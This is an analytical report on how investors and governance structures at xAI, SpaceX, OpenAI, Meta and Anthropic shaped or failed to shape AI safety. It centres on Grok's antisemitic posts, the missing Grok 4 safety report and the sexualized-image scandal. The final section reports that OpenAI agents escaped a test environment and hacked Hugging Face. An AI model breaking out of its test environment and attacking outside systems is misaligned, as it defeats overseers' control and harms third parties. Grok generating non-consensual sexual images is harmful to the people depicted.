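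The shareholders accuse Musk of taking a business opportunity that belonged to Tesla. They sued well before Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI, so their case is about xAI's founding, not that investment. Other shareholders had filed two related suits in the three weeks before this one. The law firm Fenwick lists insider trading, misuse of company assets and poor oversight by Tesla's board among the claims in the three suits.

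On the day the pension fund sued, Tesla's shareholders approved a move from Delaware to Texas and a bylaw requiring derivative suits to be filed in Texas courts. The two sides then spent almost two years arguing over which state's courts should hear the case.

In March 2026 Kathaleen McCormick, the head of Delaware's Chancery Court, agreed to hand her Musk cases to other judges after Musk's lawyers accused her of bias, which she denied, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Cases in Delaware to Be Reassigned After Bias Alleged* (2026). Two weeks later, on 13 April, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed all three suits because of the Texas bylaw, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects “Race to the Courthouse”* (2026) explains.

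The shareholders had argued that the bylaw came too late to apply to suits they had already filed, and that Texas law would disadvantage them. David rejected both arguments, according to A&O Shearman's *Court Enforces Texas Forum Selection Bylaw Retroactively*. She held that a court could consider the circumstances at the time the defendants first appeared in the case, and by then the bylaw was in force. She also noted that the plaintiffs didn't claim Tesla had misled shareholders about what the bylaw would do, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move*.

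The shareholders appealed to Delaware's Supreme Court on 13 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). No ruling has been publicly reported since. The courts have still not decided whether Musk wronged Tesla by founding xAI, two and a half years after the pension fund sued.

A merger between Tesla and SpaceX might have ended the case, because shareholders often lose the right to sue on a company's behalf when a merger turns their shares into stock in another company. Both boards had set up special committees by October to consider closer ties, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. The talks have ended, so that risk is gone for now.

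Harbor would find it harder to sue over a similar conflict at SpaceX than the Tesla shareholders did, because they filed in Delaware, where they didn't need to own 3% of the company. SpaceX's charter also lets its directors take most business opportunities elsewhere, so Harbor would struggle to argue that a new Musk company had taken one from SpaceX.

### Selling the shares

Harbor can sell at any time, since the lock-up covers only people who held shares before the listing. But its sale would barely affect the price. Investors traded roughly 100 million SpaceX shares a day in the weeks before the October lock-up release, and Harbor's whole stake is less than 4% of a day's trading. The share price also fell 12% in the 30 days to 27 November, from $145.23 to $127.44, so even a much larger sale could go unnoticed among the usual movements.

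If enough investors sold to push SpaceX's share price down by a tenth, its acquisitions would cost it more. In an all-stock purchase the size of Cursor's, at about $132 a share, it would have to issue about 50 million extra shares, which is only 0.4% of the company.

SpaceX's shares lost 41% between their highest close in June and 4 August, while investors were complaining about spending on AI. The company's capital spending still rose from $18.4 billion in the second quarter (XTB's figure) to $19.6 billion in the third. Building projects take months to cancel, so this isn't a perfect test. But if a fall of that size didn't reduce the spending investors objected to, a smaller one over Grok's safety tests seems unlikely to change xAI's release practices.

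Index funds have even less freedom to leave, because they promise to hold every company in an index in proportion to its weight, whatever their managers think of it. A new Nasdaq rule made SpaceX eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index after only 15 trading days. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* said this would drive "forced buying" by funds that track the index. If Harbor held SpaceX through such a fund, it could not sell SpaceX alone. It could leave the fund, switch to one that excludes SpaceX, or ask the fund's manager to vote for safety proposals.

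Selling also weakens Harbor's other options. Harbor must keep at least $1 million of stock to make a proposal, and a member of a group that sues on SpaceX's behalf can't sell if that would take the group's stake below 3%. A sensible compromise would be to sell most of the shares, explain why publicly, and keep enough to make a proposal every year.

### Protesting in public

Large pension funds protested in a letter that the Council of Institutional Investors sent on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX shares began trading. The other signatories included New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, and the state treasurers of Illinois, Washington, Connecticut and Oregon. A portfolio manager at California's teachers' pension fund, the chief investment officer of the Los Angeles County employees' fund and the British pension manager Railpen also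 signed.

Besides equal votes or an expiry date for unequal ones, the letter asked for:

- a substantially independent board, with either an independent chair or a lead independent director who has clear powers
- fully independent board committees
- no forced arbitration, and no bans on class actions or jury trials
- no 3% floor for derivative suits and no new limits on shareholder proposals
- independent review of conflicts of interest, including dealings with Musk's other companies
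- a meeting with Musk and the board.

None of the requests concerned AI safety or Grok. That may be weak evidence of how much the signatories care about AI safety, since the council mainly works on shareholders' rights. SOC Investment Group's warning to potential buyers was also about other matters, namely SpaceX's valuation, transparency and governance, according to Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance*.

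SpaceX made no visible concession. It priced its shares two days after the letter's date and listed with the unequal votes, the 3% floor and the restrictions on lawsuits in place. It isn't publicly known whether Musk or the board met the council. The signatories' strongest threat was that they might not buy, but SpaceX sold every share on offer.

The changes would have let Harbor join a class action, for example, or sue on SpaceX's behalf without finding allies who held $54 billion of shares. But only the change to equal votes would have given its safety proposal a realistic chance of passing over Musk's opposition.

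Harbor could write its own letter about Grok. It wouldn't need a minimum holding, and the bylaws' limits on proposals and lawsuits wouldn't prevent it. The letter could cite the White House accord that Musk signed in September. Signatures from officials like DiNapoli and Levine would help, because they answer to voters as well as pension savers and can take the complaint to legislators if SpaceX ignores it.

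## Grok's safety failures and how investors responded

xAI's investors have had at least three occasions to write the kind of letter that Harbor, the imaginary investor, might send. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, and a day later xAI released a new model without a safety report. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok to make millions of sexualized images, many of real women.

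### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On Tuesday 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X published a series of antisemitic posts and praised Hitler. GBH (2025) reported that X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, quit the next day, as xAI was about to release its next model. The timing alone doesn't show that she left because of the posts.

Musk admitted the posts were a mistake and said the company was trying to fix the problem, according to Semafor. After the new model came out, xAI traced two further problems to the way Grok searched the internet, Fortune (2025) reported. When users asked for its surname, which it doesn't have, Grok found and repeated a viral meme that linked it to Hitler. When they asked what it thought, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said on the subject.

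xAI rewrote Grok's standing instructions and published the details on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Outsiders could then read some of what xAI had told Grok to do. The fix was quick and cheap, but it didn't commit xAI to any testing of later models.

No investor is publicly known to have complained, and xAI had little trouble raising money afterward. Series E buyers paid about twice as much per share as Series D buyers had. The higher price mostly reflects hopes for growth, so it is weak evidence of what investors thought of the posts, but any concern they had didn't keep the price from roughly doubling. *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot melts down* reports that Grok also won a US military contract soon after the posts, so at least one very large customer wasn't put off.

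### Grok 4 and the missing safety report

xAI released the new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. Eight days later, Fortune reported that xAI still hadn't published a safety report for it. Leading laboratories usually publish one, known as a "model card" or "system card", with a major release. In May 2024 xAI had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul, which included being open about how they manage severe risks.

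Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the release. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. The company may well have done so, but without a report nobody outside xAI could judge whether the tests were any good.

xAI published a model card on 20 August 2025, six weeks after the release. It published its risk management framework, the document that sets out when it considers a model safe enough to release, on the same day. A draft had appeared in February, and xAI had missed its own May deadline for revising it.

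The framework sets two numerical limits. Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with biological or chemical weapons. It must also give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. The second limit is very lenient. The framework deals mainly with large-scale malicious use and loss of control over AI. It has no comparable limit for sexualized images of real people, so xAI could have followed the framework fully and still had the scandal four months later.

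xAI's position in Europe was also partial. The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with its AI law, and it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025 xAI said it would sign only the safety chapter, which covers the most severe risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave xAI a D in both the July and December 2025 editions of its AI Safety Index. Anthropic got the highest grade both times, a C+. Outside experts set the grades using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. This method rewards disclosure, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little will score badly. The institute has also called for much stricter limits on AI than most companies accept. Even so, the grades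 give investors a comparison they can't easily make themselves.

Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model. SpaceX lists that law and a similar one in New York among its regulatory risks. Investors who want xAI to publish safety information can therefore cite the law, but they would have to negotiate over what it leaves to the company, such as how strict the limits are and who checks the results.

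Bloomberg Law reported that xAI had been preparing Series E for months before announcing it. The round's investors probably negotiated mostly after the July posts and the argument over Grok 4, when they could still have declined to invest. None has disclosed a condition about testing or safety reports.

### The sexualized images

In late December 2025, X users found they could tag Grok under someone's photograph and ask it to undress or sexualize the person. The results appeared publicly on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images, or about 190 a minute, in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, according to Fortune (2026).

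Some of the images showed minors. xAI stayed silent for days after one such image appeared on 28 December, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). An apology that circulated in the meantime was written by Grok at a user's request, and xAI had not posted it.

xAI announced its $20 billion round on 6 January, while the images were still appearing. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk’s xAI*, pointed out the next day that the company was raising billions without having brought the problem under control.

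Governments were quicker to respond. European regulators ordered X to keep all its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, BTW Media reported. Carleton University's *Why Canada’s Reaction to the Grok Scandal Is So Muted* lists reactions from six other governments, ranging from a warning of legal consequences in India to blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into whether X had broken the country's online safety law, according to Welle and Weatherbed (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with an investigation into xAI on 14 January, according to Common Sense Media's *Statement on Investigation Into xAI Over Explicit AI-Generated Images* (2026).

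xAI restricted the tool in two steps. On 9 January it limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool but left it working for anyone willing to pay. On 14 January it announced a block for all users, including subscribers, on using Grok's account to edit photographs of real people so that they appear in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

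| Date | Governments | xAI and its investors | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 January 2026 | – | xAI announces Series E | Hinchliffe |
| By 8 January | India threatens legal action; the EU orders X to keep documents | – | Carleton University; BTW Media |
| 9 January | – | xAI limits image tools on X to paying users | Bloomberg Law |
| 10–12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom opens its investigation | – | Carleton University; Welle and Weatherbed |
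| 14 January | California opens its investigation | xAI extends restrictions to all users | Common Sense Media; Bloomberg Law |
| Mid-January | – | Tesla agrees to invest $2 billion in xAI | SpaceX prospectus |
| 2 February | – | SpaceX buys xAI at the Series E price | SpaceX prospectus |

Governments acted before xAI introduced either restriction. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia look more important than California's investigation, because xAI had probably begun work on the wider restriction before Bonta announced the investigation that day. xAI also said it would restrict features in places where non-consensual deepfakes are illegal, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Canada's largest pension fund faces scrutiny*. It would have had little reason to base restrictions on local law if it had been responding mainly to its shareholders.

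*The latest on Grok's gross AI deepfakes problem*, a short news item from around the time of California's announcement, reported that people could still use Grok to undress women after the restrictions, despite reports that xAI had fixed the problem.

### App stores and courts

Apple and Google could have acted faster than any court, because most people get the X and Grok apps through their stores. SpaceX warned investors that the apps could be suspended or removed for breaking the stores' rules. It acknowledged that it had already lost access to some national markets but described removal from the stores only as a possibility, which suggests that neither store had removed the apps.

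Google was also a SpaceX shareholder. Its votes couldn't have changed anything at SpaceX, but it could have used its app store to cut Grok off from many Android users within hours. Doing that to a competitor's chatbot would have invited a complaint to the competition authorities, which may be one reason for its caution.

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer, sued over images that Grok made of her. Musk's company almost immediately countersued, arguing that X's terms of service required her to bring any dispute in Texas, Fortune reported.

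Two proposed class actions followed in California's federal courts, on 23 January and 16 March 2026. Baltimore sued on 24 March under its consumer protection law. The people suing want damages, and all three cases also seek court orders that could force xAI to change the tool. A judge could therefore impose limits on Grok that shareholders can only request. SpaceX said it would defend itself vigorously, and its prospectus records no ruling in any of the cases.

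Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees privacy at X and xAI for the European Union, may have the most financial leverage of any regulator. In February 2026 it opened a large inquiry into how Grok uses the personal data of Europeans, including children. EU privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's yearly worldwide revenue, and regulators can count the revenue of the whole corporate group. In 2025 SpaceX's AI segment, which includes xAI and X, had revenue of $3.2 billion, so the maximum fine for those businesses alone would have been $128 million. SpaceX as a whole had revenue of $18.7 billion, so buying xAI exposed its shareholders to a possible fine of up to $747 million. That maximum will rise as SpaceX's revenue grows.

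### How investors reacted in January

*The Atlantic* asked several of xAI's top investors about the images, and they said nothing, according to Welle and Weatherbed. Nvidia and AMD, which supply xAI and own stock in it, also said nothing, as did Google, Apple and Oracle.

Investors had paid about two-thirds of the Series E money by the end of December, before most of the images appeared. The rest seems to have arrived in the first quarter of 2026. Some of the later buyers may have signed binding agreements in December, and such agreements rarely let a buyer withdraw because of bad publicity.

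Tesla has less of an excuse, because it agreed to invest its $2 billion within days of xAI's second restriction. Its board therefore knew about the scandal, and Tesla still paid the full Series E price. About ten weeks before the agreement, on 6 November, Tesla's shareholders had declined to endorse the purchase.

The sale to SpaceX on 2 February gave investors no practical way to exit. SpaceX let only "eligible service providers", a term that covers current and former staff, choose cash for their xAI shares. A fund that wanted to cut ties with Grok had to accept SpaceX stock and wait for the listing.

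### A Canadian pension fund's demands

The Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, which invests the funds of Canada's main public pension, is the only financier known to have asked xAI for specific safeguards. It had put US$300 million into xAI's debt to help pay for the company's second data center in Memphis, according to Pension Policy International's *Canada Pension Plan’s investment arm criticized over funding for Elon Musk’s xAI*. The board had disclosed the investment in a routine quarterly notice in August 2025.

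Critics brought up the investment again in January. Charlie Angus, a former member of Canada's parliament, asked whether the pension plan would invest in pornography sites next. A spokesperson told the *Toronto Star* that the board wasn't endorsing how people used Grok, DeSmog reported. About a week after xAI's second restriction, the board's chief public affairs officer, Michel Leduc, went much further in a statement to Benefits and Pensions Monitor. He called the misuse "deplorable" and said the board would push for:

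- blocks that stop Grok from generating non-consensual sexualized images, or any involving minors, and not only action after someone has posted them
- an independent safety assessment
- regular transparency reports
- a clear division of responsibility between the team that builds the model and the team that moderates X, with oversight by the board of directors
- a plan for responding to incidents.

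These requests are serious, covering outside testing, published reports and limits on image tools. They lack only a demand that xAI delay releases until a model passes its tests. They also show that an investor can make such requests openly without waiting for an annual meeting.

But the pension board's statement came after xAI had announced the wider block, so it can't have caused that change. Leduc said what the board would do but didn't describe any earlier requests. He also said that safeguards were a matter for the company that operates Grok, and that the board would keep its money in xAI, so the board made its demands while giving up its most obvious threat.

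The board had little other leverage over xAI. It announced the US$300 million in its notice for the June 2025 quarter, so the money was probably part of the $5 billion that xAI borrowed that month. If so, the board held 6% of that debt and had no votes. It could have refused to lend again, but xAI soon stopped needing it. On 2 March 2026, about six weeks after Leduc's statement, SpaceX took out its bridge loan and used it to repay xAI's lenders early. The board would have got all its money back with interest, and possibly a share of the early repayment penalty, but lost whatever influence it had.

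Neither the board nor xAI has publicly described a meeting about the five requests. The block on editing photographs partly meets one of them. The request for director oversight appears unmet, since neither committee of SpaceX's board is responsible for reviewing models before release. If an independent assessment took place, xAI hasn't published it.

### What SpaceX told buyers of its shares

By May 2026, SpaceX was disclosing Grok's failures to potential investors in its prospectus. It singled out the "Spicy" mode of its image generator, Imagine, and the "Unhinged" mode of Grok's voice assistant. SpaceX said such modes give users more flexibility and control but bring "heightened risks", including potential non-consensual or exploitative images, misinformation and abusive content. It warned that the modes could also lead to investigations, lawsuits, lost advertisers and limits on where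 it could sell its products.

SpaceX also warned that new laws might force it to change, restrict or withdraw "less constrained modes". The wording suggests it expected to keep offering them until a government objected. It didn't promise to test these modes more strictly, and said more generally that its testing might not find every problem before a release.

*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* noted that companies have to disclose such risks, and that some of those SpaceX listed may never happen. Disclosure also protects SpaceX, because a shareholder who loses money after another Grok scandal will struggle to argue that the company hid the danger, even if it did nothing to reduce it.

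The prospectus also listed an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission into several companies' chatbots, including xAI's. The commission wants to know how the companies judged the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. If it publishes its findings, investors may learn more about xAI's testing than they could by asking the company.

The scandal may have hurt sales. The AI segment's advertising sales fell by $100 million in the first quarter of 2026, when most of the scandal took place. SpaceX blamed a temporary problem caused by rebuilding its tools for advertisers. That may be the whole explanation, though the scandal also gave brands a reason to avoid X. Subscription revenue grew by $177 million in the same quarter, more than making up for the loss, so shareholders who looked only at sales had little reason to ask for stricter limits on Grok.

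### The $530 million legal reserve

By the end of 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for probable legal losses. Press coverage linked the reserve partly to complaints about Grok's images. SpaceX doesn't divide it by case, but the dates suggest that most of it was for other things, because the earliest image lawsuit in its accounts began on 23 January 2026.

Two older cases could account for nearly 60% of SpaceX's reserve. The judge in X's video patent case added $67 million in interest to the jury's award, which brought the total to $172 million. The European Commission's €120 million fine was worth about $140 million. SpaceX is appealing both decisions, so it may have set aside less than the full amounts.

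The reserve then shrank as the Grok cases were filed. It stood at $399 million at the end of March 2026, after both class actions and Baltimore's suit had begun, and at just over $350 million in SpaceX's first quarterly report as a listed company. Accounting rules require a company to set money aside only when it considers a loss probable and can reasonably estimate it. SpaceX apparently didn't think the image cases met that standard, or thought they would cost little. Its assessment could change quickly if a court let one of the class actions proceed on behalf of everyone whose picture Grok had altered.

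Even the full $530 million would be a small cost for SpaceX, which spent that much on capital projects about every two and a half days in the third quarter of 2026.

### Warnings before the listing

A group of nonprofits warned in May 2026 that xAI's poor safety record could become a liability for SpaceX's investors. Devin Kim, an engineer who had worked on Grok and left xAI in September 2025, sued xAI and SpaceX on 9 June, three days before SpaceX's shares began trading. He says xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, and he now runs an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

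Kim says he repeatedly criticized xAI for failing to make safety a priority. He worried in particular that Grok could encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026). In his complaint, he cites Grok's hateful output as proof that he was right and argues that xAI's neglect of safety may have broken laws on consumer protection, unfair business practices, and weapons and explosives. These are one side's claims, and xAI and SpaceX hadn't commented when the suit became public. But Kim worked on the model, and he describes the kind of internal disagreement that companies rarely disclose in a prospectus.

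Investors could read his allegations before they paid, and SpaceX still sold every share at the price it had set. AkademikerPension, a Danish pension fund, did refuse to invest and put SpaceX on its exclusion list shortly before the listing. The fund couldn't justify a value above $1 trillion even on optimistic assumptions, while the market expected at least $1.8 trillion, according to European Pensions' *Denmark’s AkademikerPension excludes SpaceX ahead of Nasdaq debut*. The fund also had serious concerns about SpaceX's management. Those concerns may have included Grok, but the reasons it gave were price and management in general. The large American pension funds that protested in the same week didn't mention Grok either.

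### Pressure that nobody would see

Investors may have objected privately even though none complained in public. A large investor who was angry about the images would probably have called Musk or a senior executive, because public criticism could lower the value of the investor's own shares and keep it out of Musk's next funding round. Antonio Gracias could have raised the matter at a SpaceX board meeting once SpaceX owned xAI, and the minutes would be private. An investor could also have asked for a safety briefing before sending its last Series E payment, and xAI could have agreed without telling anyone.

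Some of this could still become public. Plaintiffs in the class actions can ask a judge to order xAI to hand over internal emails about the image tool, including any in which an investor complained or an executive explained why xAI restricted it. European regulators can examine the documents they ordered X to keep. If investors did press xAI in early January, those records are the most likely place to find evidence that they did so before the governments acted.

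## Whether founder control explains xAI's safety record

Musk has voting control of xAI, and the company has a poor safety record, but the first may not have caused the second. At least four explanations fit the events at xAI, but they predict different things about companies where the founder has less power or where outside shareholders' votes are known.

| Explanation | What it predicts at other companies |
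| --- | --- |
| Investors wanted more caution and founder control blocked them | Investors with more leverage press for caution, and most outside holders vote for safety proposals that the founder defeats |
| Investors didn't want more caution | Investors who intervene do so to protect growth or their money, and safety proposals do badly even among outside holders |
| Only investors content with Musk's methods bought in | Funds that own a company without having chosen its founder, such as index funds, are keener on safety proposals |
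| Rivalry and weak regulation would have produced the same releases under any owner | Laboratories with different owners take similar risks |

xAI's own history offers little to test these with. The nearest thing to a free vote was at Tesla, where shareholders cast more votes for investing in xAI than against it, but nobody asked them how xAI should test Grok.

### What OpenAI's investors pressed for in 2023

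In November 2023, OpenAI had no controlling founder, and a nonprofit board governed it. Its venture investors had bought a claim on profits but had "no actual control" (Mathews, 2023, *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*). On 17 November, the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid".

Safety was part of the dispute. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that hindered safe AI development. Piedmont Exedra (2026) covered his testimony about the report in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, gives an example. Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and a director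 later learned it had approved only one.

*OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Microsoft, Thrive Capital and Tiger Global were working to reinstate Altman. Mathews reported that some venture firms were considering suing the board and hoped to preserve investments that might become worthless. A planned sale of staff shares would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion, three times its valuation that April, and would probably have collapsed without Altman.

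The board reinstated Altman five days after firing him. Investors without votes got what they wanted, but the staff probably influenced the board more. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Sutskever testified that he changed his mind because he feared the turmoil would destroy the company. The staff also stood to make money from the share sale, so their threat is weak evidence of their views on safety.

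This is moderately good evidence against the idea that investors push for caution whenever no founder can stop them. It would be stronger if the board had clearly told investors that safety was at stake. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors and thought the affair was "amateur city", Courthouse News reported. Microsoft had $13 billion at risk and might have wanted Altman back whatever it thought about safety. Nadella also had a commercial reason for objecting to one proposed director, who had ties to Google, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*.

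Microsoft's contracts show that an investor without votes can still secure rights if it negotiates before investing. Microsoft won the right to place 20 employees inside OpenAI and to take part in "major decisions" about selling the technology, and it had a role in the joint safety committee. No xAI investor has disclosed similar rights. The venture firms Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, which bought xAI's Series B shares in 2024, also had money in OpenAI during the crisis, so they had seen how much trouble a dispute over a chief executive's honesty could cause.

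### How Meta's other shareholders vote

Meta is the closest match to SpaceX. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls it through shares that carry ten votes each, and its shareholders have voted on several proposals about AI and child safety. corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* estimated how the other shareholders voted at the May 2026 meeting by subtracting Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes from the votes against each proposal. The official counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) give the same percentages.

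| Shareholder proposal | Support, all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on antisemitism and hate on Meta's platforms | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on linking executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Change to the unequal share structure | 26.5% | 85.2% |

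The method assumes that Zuckerberg voted all his shares against these proposals. This assumption looks safe, because other holders cast only about 1.5 billion votes on each one, and every proposal in the table drew more than 3.6 billion votes against.

Meta's outside shareholders are willing to oppose management. By the same method, only 44.6% of them supported the director John Elkann, and 85% supported changing the share structure. Yet they voted two to one against the AI data report and eight to one against the child-safety report. If every Meta share had carried one vote, the proposal on share structure would have passed with about 70%, while the AI data report would have failed with about 27%. None of these safety measures failed because of Zuckerberg's control, though it did prevent shareholders from gaining more voting power.

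The child-safety result is striking because juries had ruled against Meta two months earlier. Investors with more than $800 million of Meta stock backed the proposal, according to Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), which argued for it. Some shareholders may have cared about child safety but thought executive pay was the wrong tool. None of the proposals asked for testing before an AI model's release, which Harbor wants from SpaceX, so support for such testing could be higher or lower. The AI data proposal won 9.93% at an earlier meeting, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta*, and its support has barely changed since.

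Index funds hold Meta shares regardless of what their managers think of Zuckerberg, so Meta's shareholders are less self-selected than xAI's were. If xAI's investors stayed quiet only because Musk's admirers had bought the shares, Meta's shareholders should be much more willing to back safety proposals. A third of their votes went to the most popular proposal. Self-selection may explain part of the silence at xAI, but general indifference probably explains more.

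American pension funds had similar priorities when they wrote to SpaceX, and they didn't mention Grok in their letter. The Council of Institutional Investors also tracks directors who approve unequal voting rights before a company goes public, so that its members can consider voting against them. That could matter to SpaceX directors who sit on other boards, because Musk can protect their seats at SpaceX but not at companies he doesn't control.

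SpaceX's first annual meeting as a listed company should provide a direct test if someone submits a proposal about Grok. If outside shareholders supported it as strongly as Meta's outside shareholders supported the AI data report, it would get 5% to 6% of all votes.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic combines founder control with a body that the founders don't formally control. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the company's October 2026 filing to go public created a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and is held by a company the seven co-founders own. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. New stock can't dilute the share, but it disappears if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

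An independent group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors through a share of its own, so the founders' votes don't decide most board seats. Anthropic says the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. In principle, the directors elected by the trust could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whereas SpaceX's directors can't dismiss Musk. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

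Public shareholders have no more say over Anthropic's models than SpaceX's shareholders have over Grok. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares elected one of Anthropic's seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Afterward, the trust fills four seats and the founders' share of the vote decides the other three, which leaves investors with less say than before. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic had to ask its shareholders to approve founder control. That suggests investors will give up votes when they trust the founders or badly want the shares.

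Anthropic's trust may be a weaker check than it looks. Its members choose their own successors, and its governing agreement isn't public. For one of the trust's four board seats, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice of director, or a removal that doesn't allege misconduct, and send the question to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, is on that committee. There is no public record of the trust overruling the founders about a model's release.

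The 50.1% share is also too new to have affected Anthropic's safety record, so its better grades in 2025 are not evidence for this combination. The filing shows only that a founder can control shareholder votes while someone else has the power to choose most directors. xAI's investors could have asked for a similar arrangement before they invested. Anthropic is also a public-benefit corporation, which protects its directors from some investor lawsuits if they put safety ahead of profit. xAI gave up that status in 2024.

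### When founder control protects caution

A founder whom investors can't remove can also refuse their demands for speed. Suppose an AI lab discovers, a week before a release, that its new model can substantially help someone make a dangerous virus. Fixing the problem will take four months, and competitors will win customers in the meantime. A chief executive whom shareholders can remove might be fired for waiting, and the replacement would know that the delay was the reason, but a founder with secure voting control could hold the release until the problem was fixed.

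OpenAI's crisis strengthens this argument. Its board had the formal power to fire Altman but reinstated him within a week because the investors, the staff and the main business partner all wanted him back. A founder with a majority of the votes and the loyalty of the staff would have been much harder to overrule. The Meta results also support the argument, because outside shareholders would have rejected the AI and child-safety proposals even if they had controlled the company.

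Founders with control often have room to be cautious as well. Technology companies that went public with unequal voting rights beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with equal voting rights trailed by 2.4 points, according to research that Lichtenberg cites. The gap may exist because the most promising companies are the ones that can insist on unequal votes, but investors evidently don't avoid founder control. SpaceX has further room to delay the next Grok because Anthropic and Google pay it for computing either way.

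How founder control affects safety depends on what the founder chooses to do. At Meta, it allowed a less cautious decision. According to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited by Proxy Impact, the company loosened the safety limits on its chatbots to increase traffic, and Zuckerberg overruled staff who objected.

Musk has delayed models, but apparently over quality rather than safety. He promised Grok 4.7 for 12 September 2026, then said it needed a few more days. The likely reason was that training had penalized long answers too heavily, so the model gave up early on hard tasks, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). That week Musk also said Grok 4.8 was about to begin reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. It had only just begun that stage on 10 November, and he gave a rewrite of xAI's software as one reason for the delay, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says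 Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). These delays show that he can hold a model back without a visible shareholder revolt. The clearest safety restriction, the January block on undressing people in photographs, came after several governments had acted.

Musk did endorse a general slowdown. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for more time between major advances so that laboratories could test new models properly. Musk replied, "Dario is right", according to *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026). Sam Altman went further and promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). Musk's reply did not commit xAI to any action, though he signed the White House accord later that month.

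SpaceX released Grok 4.7, its most capable model up to then, nine days after the endorsement. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the model had new safeguards and set records on two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, one about biology and the other about hacking. No investor had publicly asked for those safeguards, so this is some evidence that a founder-controlled laboratory can become more careful on its own. It isn't evidence of a slower pace, because in June Musk had announced plans for a model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year, according to *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (IANS, 2026).

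### Rivalry, and the limits of comparing four companies

Musk might be willing to slow down only if his competitors did too. In August he argued that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did, though Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, couldn't follow his reasoning. If Musk believes his own argument, he would see little point in using his votes to delay Grok while his competitors continued.

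Serious problems have also occurred at laboratories with other structures. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as Wheatley noted. Anthropic disclosed in September that people had used Claude to try to create biological weapons and scam dating app users, Brewster reported. These cases support the view that rivalry and weak rules make all the leading laboratories take risks.

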